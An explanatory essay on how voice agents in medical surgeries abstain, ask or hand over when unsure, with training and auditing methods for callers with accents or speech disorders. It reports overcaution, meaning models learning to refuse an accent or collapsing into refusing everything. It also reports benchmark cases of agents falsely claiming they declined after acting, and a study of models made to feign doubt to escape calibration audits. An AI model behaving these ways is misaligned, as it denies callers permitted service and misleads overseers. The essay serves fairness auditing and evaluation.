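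Godwin paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, taken at about the same point in each attempt. If the model's confidence is *c*⁺ in the successful attempt and *c*⁻ in the failed one, the training minimises

[max(0, 0.2 − *c*⁺ + *c*⁻)]²

The loss is zero when the confidence for the successful attempt is at least 0.2 higher than for the failed one. With confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, the gap is 0.1 too small, so the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. On 100 new simulated starting positions, the AUROC rose to 0.74, but the robot completed 55% of its tasks instead of 58%.

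A simple probe attached to the original model reached 0.64 without changing the model's movements. The difference between 0.74 and 0.64 could be due to chance, so a developer may reasonably prefer the probe. Godwin did not choose an alarm threshold or test a handover. The method also needs failed attempts to learn from, and developers should not risk dropping Mrs Hague to collect them.

Confidence scores can also restrain a model that corrects transcripts. Hernandez and colleagues trained such a model on disordered speech. Without the scores, it changed "teased" to "asked", which was far more frequent in its training data, but it kept "teased" when it had them. On unfamiliar dysarthric speech, the model with scores tried to correct 31% of low-confidence sentences and only 5% of high-confidence ones.

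Letting the model correct only sentences that contained a low-confidence word worked nearly as well as training it with confidence scores. The word error rate was 10.7%, 0.1 points higher than the trained version's. The trained version was also sensitive to how the researchers calculated confidence. With another recogniser's transcripts, the best setting lowered the error rate from 8.6% to 8.5%, and the worst raised it to 15.4%. The tests used recordings of people with mostly mild to moderate disorders, so they show little about severe ones.

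### Learning to refuse an accent

A model trained to hold back may learn to recognise the kind of caller it often mishears, because that is easier than recognising the words it has misheard. Suppose an agent understands people with a certain accent 60% of the time. In half of their calls it has a 90% chance of being right, and in the other half 30%. With a penalty of 3, the average scores are:

| What the agent does with these callers | Average score per call |
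|---|---|
| Acts on every call | −0.6 |
| Refuses every call | 0 |
| Acts only on the clearer half | 0.3 |

Refusing the accent achieves two thirds of the possible improvement, and all it takes is recognising the accent.

Training can get stuck once the model refuses every question. Many of these methods have the model answer the same question several times and reinforce the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is a refusal, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 can cause so much abstention early in training that the model never recovers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows mathematically how a similar collapse can happen.

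Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) produced such a collapse in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their model got 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered. With a penalty of about 3 for wrong answers, it kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it learned to say "I don't know" and ended up answering at most 3% of the problems, although it could have solved most of them. The ideal response to that penalty was to keep answering the problems it nearly always got right.

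Caution can spread in this way because training on one example also changes how a model treats similar ones. In another experiment, a model judged whether computer programs contained a bug. Before training, it correctly recognized 80% of the bug-free programs. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained it only on programs with bugs, and after 30 steps it said every bug-free program had a bug too. This was a single run, and neither experiment involved speech. But a developer who taught caution using only misheard recordings of people who have had a stroke would be taking the same risk.

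The training data should therefore include many recordings that the agent heard correctly from the same people. In Godwin's pairing, both attempts come from the same task, so the model can't reduce its loss just by recognising that a task is hard. As a further safeguard, a developer could similarly pair a recording that the agent misheard with one that it heard correctly from the same speaker, though nobody appears to have tried this. The accent would be the same in both recordings, so the model would have to find some other difference.

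The order of training may matter too. In logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov let a model choose between giving an unproved answer for a small guaranteed reward and giving a proof for a larger reward, which it received only if the proof passed a check. When the reward was unfavourable from the start, the model's share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15%. When the model was first trained with rewards only for valid proofs, its share of honest answers under the same unfavourable reward was 67% or more in all three runs. For a voice agent, this suggests first improving recognition for the worst-served callers, then adding the penalty for mistakes.

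### Caution only for familiar groups

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by remaining overconfident about people who were rare or absent in its training data. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had a calibration error seven times as high on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. The 2025 competition's recordings came mainly from people with Parkinson's disease, so an agent that learned caution from them might be as overconfident as before with someone who has cerebral palsy.

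A model may learn little about a small group even when its training data includes that group. In the earlier example of 100 calls, the agent got 75 of 90 right for most callers and 5 of 10 for people like Mrs Hague. If it states 80% confidence every time, its average squared error is 0.16. If it learns to state 83% for most callers and 50% for the others, the error falls only to 0.15. The Brier reward is therefore higher for the fairer scores, but only by 0.01 per call, and other changes during training could easily outweigh that. A developer can strengthen the incentive by using more recordings from the small group or by giving its errors more weight, as group DRO does.

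Average results can also hide harm to these groups. Nguyen and colleagues found that several changes to their recogniser made no difference overall but made it worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

### Rewarding the right appointment

An agent can abstain by just declining or by finding Mrs Hague a receptionist, but only the second helps her. Training can reflect this if the score depends on what happens after the agent abstains. In this invented example, a correct booking by the agent still scores 1 and a wrong one −3.

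| What happens when the agent holds back | Score | The agent should act only above |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring ignores it | 0 | 75% |
| The caller gets no appointment | −1 | 50% |
| A receptionist makes the right booking | 0.8 | 95% |

The agent now transfers the man it understands 60% of the time if a receptionist is free, and books his appointment itself if nobody else can help him. The score must depend on the appointment, not the transfer. If half of the callers give up in the queue, the average score for a transfer is −0.1, and the threshold drops to about 73%. An agent that earned 0.8 for every transfer would keep sending people to a queue that many of them abandon.

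The same reward can include a small penalty for each question, larger for callers who find speaking tiring. The agent would earn the penalty back only if the answer led to the right booking. It could then learn that asking works with Mr Nowak but seldom with Mrs Hague.

Researchers have started to train parts of this restraint. Learning-to-defer methods account for the human's errors during training, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* cites several recent methods that reward language models for asking for clarification. But no one appears to have published work that trains a voice agent on whether its questions and handovers succeeded and then tests it with people who have strong accents or speech disabilities.

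This training needs thousands of conversations, so developers will want to use simulated callers. If a simulated Mrs Hague answers every question in a clear synthetic voice, the agent will learn that asking her again nearly always works. The simulation has to make her second answer as hard to recognise as her first, which is difficult because copied voices tend to lose some of the accent.

Real calls could supply some of the missing evidence. When Mrs Hague pressed 2 for the fifteenth, the surgery's record showed both what the recogniser had heard and what she wanted. With callers' permission, a supplier could collect such records from many surgeries, including records of calls the agent heard correctly. These would leave out people who cannot use the keypad or who hung up. The supplier would have to recruit those callers separately, and should pay them for their time.

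## How can outsiders check that the restraint is honest and well placed?

A surgery that buys a voice agent usually has only the supplier's word that the agent holds back at the right moments. Patients' groups know even less, since developers often have no legal duty to disclose error rates. To check the supplier's claim, an auditor needs to have people call with requests the auditor knows in advance, record what the agent does with each request, and separate the results by group of callers. The callers should be real people, because an agent that holds back correctly with a synthetic voice may not do so with a human one.

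### What to count for each group

Suppose an auditor recruits 100 people whom the agent generally hears well and 100 whom it hears badly. Each person calls the agent once to move an appointment to a date the auditor has chosen. The results might look like this invented example.

| | Well-heard callers | Badly heard callers |
|---|---|---|
| Booked without asking | 80, of which 2 wrong | 40, of which 2 wrong |
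| Booked after a question | 15, of which 1 wrong | 30, of which 18 wrong |
| Handed over | 5, all booked correctly | 30, of which 12 hung up |
| Average time to a booking after handover | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Held back although it had heard the date correctly | 12 of 20 | 27 of 60 |
| Right appointment in the end | 97 | 68 |

When the agent books without asking, it gets 2.5% of the dates wrong for callers it hears well and 5% for callers it hears badly. A supplier that reported only these figures could truthfully say its agent is at least 95% accurate for both groups. But 32 of the callers it hears badly end up without the right appointment, compared with 3 of those it hears well.

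Each of these measures can improve while the service gets worse. The error rate falls if the agent turns away everyone it finds difficult to understand. If it never checks anything, coverage rises to 100% and over-abstention disappears. Bookings made after a question become more accurate if the agent questions only people it already understands. The average wait gets shorter when people hang up, because those who would have waited longest are left out of the average.

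The bottom row comes closest to a single answer, but it counts a wrong date and an abandoned call as equally bad, and it doesn't show the supplier what to fix. In this example the questions cause the most harm, since 18 of the 30 people who answered one got the wrong date. The surgery would gain more from a keypad option than from a better confidence threshold.

Over-abstention is the hardest of these to measure from outside. Before it asks anything, the software has to record the date it would have booked, so that the auditor can compare that date with the true one. A surgery can require this record in its contract.

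Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues face the same problem with text agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They propose twelve measures and average many of them into one reliability score. They leave safety out of that score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise look excellent. One of their measures also shows why reliability should be reported with a success rate. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at the same task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that mishears Mrs Hague's date every time has a *p* of 0, so its consistency is a perfect 1.

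### Fifty-nine callers without a mistake

Suppose the surgery wants evidence that the agent gets fewer than 5% of dates wrong for people who have had a stroke. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance of *n* correct bookings in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. With 59 bookings, this chance drops just below 5%. So 59 bookings without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the general formula as

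*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

where *C* is the confidence and *R* the success rate to be shown. Drug-safety specialists use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains: if nobody among *n* patients has a given side effect, the upper limit for its rate is about 3/*n*. They apply it to subgroups of patients as well.

An auditor needs at least 59 bookings, and that is enough only if none of them is a mistake. One mistake raises the minimum to 93, and showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 bookings without a mistake. A good agent can also fail by bad luck. If its true error rate is 1%, it has about a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 bookings. Only the bookings the agent makes count towards this error rate, so if it books without asking for 40% of a group, the auditor needs about 148 callers from that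 group to see 59 bookings.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated calls by one person are not. Suppose an agent always mishears one person in ten and never mishears the other nine, so that its error rate is 10%. If 60 people ring once each, the chance of no mistakes is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If six people ring ten times each, the chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. An auditor who sees 60 flawless calls from only six people therefore has very little evidence that the agent is reliable.

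*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) shows that a test can find a gap between groups where none exists if it treats every utterance as independent. The researchers simulated two groups with the same overall error rate, each with 5,000 utterances from 100 speakers, and let the error rate vary from speaker to speaker. A standard test that ignored this variation found a significant gap in 42.6% of the simulations, when it should have done so in 5%. When they modelled each speaker's own error rate, the figure fell to 5.2%.

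The same thing happened with real recordings. The standard test showed that a recogniser made significantly fewer errors with men than with women on one part of LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud, and significantly more on another part. Each part has 40 speakers or fewer, and neither gap was significant after the researchers accounted for who was speaking. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes the simpler remedy of resampling whole speakers instead of single utterances when calculating the margin of error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly argue for explicit statistical models in AI benchmarks generally.

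To compare two groups, an auditor also needs enough people in each. Herron, Richard and colleagues give a formula in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026):

*n* > 2(*z*_α + *z*_β)²*σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the gap in word error rate that the auditor wants to detect, *σ* is the standard deviation between speakers, and the two *z* values depend on the confidence level and the desired chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group to test for a gap in either direction, or about 28 to test in one direction only. Detecting a gap of 5 points requires four times as many speakers. Recording more speech from each person barely helps, because the differences between people remain.

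Herron and colleagues suggest that when a study has few speakers, researchers may want to leave out someone whom the system understands much worse than the rest. That can make sense for estimating how well a system handles a typical speaker with a given accent. It would be a mistake in an audit of restraint, because the person left out may be Mrs Hague, and the audit is meant to check how the agent treats her.

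Each added group needs its own sample, and testing more groups makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If an auditor tests 20 groups with 59 bookings each and the true error rate is 5% in all of them, the chance that at least one group gets through without a mistake is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 117 bookings per group, or 2,340 in all. Dividing people by accent, diagnosis, age and sex at once soon becomes impossible, so an auditor has to choose a few groups in advance. These should include people with severe speech disorders, since recognisers make the most errors with them.

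### A guarantee for each group

A developer can extend a conformal guarantee from the average caller to each group by calibrating separately for each one. For example, the cutoff for people who have had a stroke would be set using only recordings of such people.

Aldirawi and Guo prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) that this works for any measure of harm that has a maximum, *B*, and never increases when the agent keeps more options open. If *R̂* is the average harm over a group's *n* recordings at a given cutoff, the developer chooses the strictest cutoff for which

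*n*/(*n* + 1) · *R̂* + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit on average harm. The second term allows for the possibility that the next caller will suffer the maximum harm.

Suppose the harm is 1 when the right date is missing from the agent's set of possible dates and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 5%. With 59 recordings, the cutoff may miss the right date in two, because (2 + 1)/60 is 5%. With 19 recordings, it may miss none. With fewer than 19, no cutoff meets the condition, so the agent must keep every date and can never book without help. Aldirawi and Guo prove that a fixed rule cannot avoid this, even if no recording contains a miss, unless it borrows data from other groups or makes further assumptions. If a wrong medicine counts as 10 instead of 1 and the limit stays the same, the minimum rises from 19 recordings to 199.

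This is still only an average over possible sets of recordings. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that with a small set, the rate a developer actually gets can be much worse than the guaranteed rate. With 19 recordings and none missed, the chance that the true error rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With 59 and none missed, it is just under 5%, which is also why an auditor needs 59 bookings without a mistake.

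The 5% is also a share of all the group's calls, not just those in which the agent acts. Suppose the agent books without asking only when one date is left in its set, which happens in 40% of calls. All of the misses could fall within that 40%, and the error rate among its bookings would then be 12.5%. An auditor therefore still has to measure the error rate separately for calls in which the agent acts.

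Within each group, the recordings and the new caller must still come from the same source, as *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) states in its version of the proof. If the stroke survivors who volunteered for recording had mild speech problems, the guarantee does not cover someone whose problems are severe.

People also belong to several groups at once. Mrs Hague has had a stroke, is a woman and may have a Yorkshire accent. Ten overlapping characteristics make up to 1,024 combinations, and calibrating each one with 19 recordings would take more than 19,000 recordings. Aldirawi and Guo show that a developer can instead calibrate each of the ten groups and combine the results. If the cutoff for stroke leaves the fifth and the fifteenth as possible dates, and the cutoff for her accent leaves the fifteenth and the sixteenth, the agent keeps all three. The guarantee then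 holds for every group, but the agent asks more questions of people who belong to several groups. Calibrating the combined set directly sometimes reduces the number of extra questions and sometimes increases it.

No method can extend a useful guarantee to every individual without strong assumptions. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) cites proofs of this. The reason is roughly that an agent could understand everyone in any finite set of recordings and still always mishear the next caller. A developer could assume that people whose voices sound similar have similar error rates, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption being true.

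### Two tests of when agents hold back

An audit also has to test what the agent does when it is unsure. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this for agents that work in text. *AgentAbstain*, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues published in July, has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data, which means that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a file might be dated 2024 when the official register lists it as 2025.

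Each pair has one task where the agent should act and one where it should not, and the agent passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts therefore scores 0%, as does one that always refuses, and one that chooses at random can be expected to score at most 25%. Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back correctly in 59.1% of those where they should not.

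The models did worst on pairs with conflicting evidence, passing 28% of them on average, compared with 67% of the pairs in which a necessary tool was missing. That is discouraging for voice agents, because a misheard date is more likely to show up as a conflict with other evidence than as a missing tool. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the model had already received the information that should have stopped it.

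In cases where the models should have held back, they did so and explained why 59.9% of the time. In 17.8% of cases they took no harmful action but didn't say there was a problem, so a caller might think the booking had gone through. In 2.6% they said they were declining after they had already acted, or made a similar false claim of restraint. An auditor who read only the replies would count these last cases as successes, so the test also checks the record of the models' actions.

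*DelegationBench*, which Pochampally (2026) published in October, focuses on permission. It has 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask for approval, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that differ in whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result. For instance, an agent tidying a folder might move a file to the bin or delete it permanently.

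Pochampally compared the choices of ten models with those of three computer-science students. A crude keyword rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the models did. But the rule's decision changed within only 9 of the 48 scenario pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed within 46% to 71% of them. Agreement with human judges is therefore poor evidence that an agent responds to what matters. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to make this point.

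All ten models also asked for approval less often when carrying out an action than when judging one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements, but when it had to do the same tasks with tools, it ended only 4.2% of them by asking the user. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Changing only the format of the question shifted how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. A surgery should not accept a supplier's questionnaire results as evidence of how its agent behaves on the telephone.

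Explicit rules worked much better. Three of the models made the right decision at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled the matter. This is a reason to have the agent confirm every date on the keypad, as in Mrs Hague's call, rather than rely on a vaguer rule such as "ask when you may have misheard".

Both benchmarks use only written instructions, so the speaker never varies and no model can mishear a request. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how an agent treats Mrs Hague. But auditors could borrow the paired design and use the pairs suggested earlier for training, in which the same speaker is heard correctly in one recording and misheard in the other. The agent would pass only if it booked the first request and checked the second. An agent that had learned to refuse requests in a particular accent would score 0% on pairs in that accent, although its error rate when acting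 would look excellent. Auditors would have to choose new pairs for each system, since different recognisers mishear different recordings.

### From the patient's words to the patient's actions

An agent can hear a patient correctly, respond sensibly and still leave them unsure what to do. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes testing the whole process. The tests would cover whether the system recognises clinically important words, keeps their meaning, gives advice that fits local care, spots danger and can reach a human who is available. They would also cover whether the patient understands the spoken answer and can act on it, and who is responsible for the system.

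Under Hussein's proposal, which sets no universal pass mark, clinicians would decide before testing which failures are critical for a particular use. Good results elsewhere could not make up for a critical failure. In Hussein's invented example, the system misses a warning sign that a Somali-speaking patient describes after an operation. That failure could keep the system from going into use, however good its average results were.

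Nobody has shown that health services could carry out this untested proposal or that it would make patients safer. The proposal seems right not to let averages hide critical failures, which is also why Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. But this makes the sample size problem worse. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of warning signs from Somali speakers, a hospital would need 299 different speakers to describe one each, and the system would have to catch them all. Actors could read out the descriptions, but they might sound very different from someone in pain.

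### Feigned doubt

All of this assumes that an agent holds back only when it is unsure. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues show that an institution could abuse this assumption. A lender that wanted to avoid certain applicants could make its model appear unsure about them, then send them through a long review that many would abandon. The model would still predict their repayments as accurately as before, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem, and regulators would see few outright refusals.

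Outsiders can detect a model that understates its confidence by comparing its confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose a voice agent reports 55% confidence for 100 callers from one district but hears 95 of them correctly. For 900 other callers, it reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 40 percentage points for the first group, but only 4 points when averaged over all 1,000 callers.

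An auditor with full access to the model could check this directly, but companies may refuse to reveal how their models work. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic procedures by which one party convinces another that a hidden calculation meets some condition without revealing anything else about it. The check has three steps:

1. The company commits to one version of its model, which it cannot swap later without detection. The auditor supplies reference examples with known answers, and the company proves that the probabilities for each one came from that model.
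2. The program sorts the examples into bands by confidence. For each band it adds up the number of examples, their confidence and the number of correct answers, all in hidden form.
3. The company proves whether the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a published limit in every band. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The researchers tested this on models that they had deliberately made unsure about some people.

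| What the model predicts | People affected | Accuracy before and after | Gap in the affected band | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone will repay a loan | 2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 11 points | 0.42 seconds |
| Whether someone has a high income | 8% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 9 points | 0.73 seconds |
| Age, from a photograph | 23% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 33 points | 333 seconds |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the gaps stood out. Auditing the loan model with 1,000 examples would take about seven minutes on a laptop. The researchers estimate that auditing the photograph model would take nearly four days. Current speech recognisers are often far larger than that model.

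The check depends on the reference examples. As the researchers removed more of the affected people from the examples, the false doubt became harder to detect. An auditor whose recordings include nobody from a targeted group will not find it at all. This is a serious weakness for speech, because people with unusual accents or severe speech disorders are most often missing from collections of recordings. The company could supply the examples itself, which would cost the auditor less, but the auditor would then have to trust the company to choose them fairly.

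The check can also miss false doubt if it pools those cases with cases of honest doubt. Suppose the agent reports 55% confidence for another 300 callers and hears only 55% of them correctly. The gap in that confidence band shrinks from 40 points to 10, and the model would pass with a limit of 15 points. Running the check separately for each group would reveal the 40-point gap, provided the auditor has enough recordings from each.

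Failing the check does not prove bad intent, since many models built in good faith are badly calibrated. Intent hardly matters for Mrs Hague, because the check would also catch a recogniser that is far too confident about slurred speech, as long as the recordings include enough of it. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues recommend investigating further when a model fails.

The check covers the model's confidence but not what the surrounding software does with it, so a company could pass this check and still set a higher threshold for some callers or put them in a slower queue. To catch this, the auditor has to go back to real calls and compare how often the agent holds back with different callers it has heard equally well. A local Healthwatch could recruit volunteers with different accents and speech disabilities to make these calls, and the surgery could set up dummy appointments for them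 to move, so that no patient loses a place.
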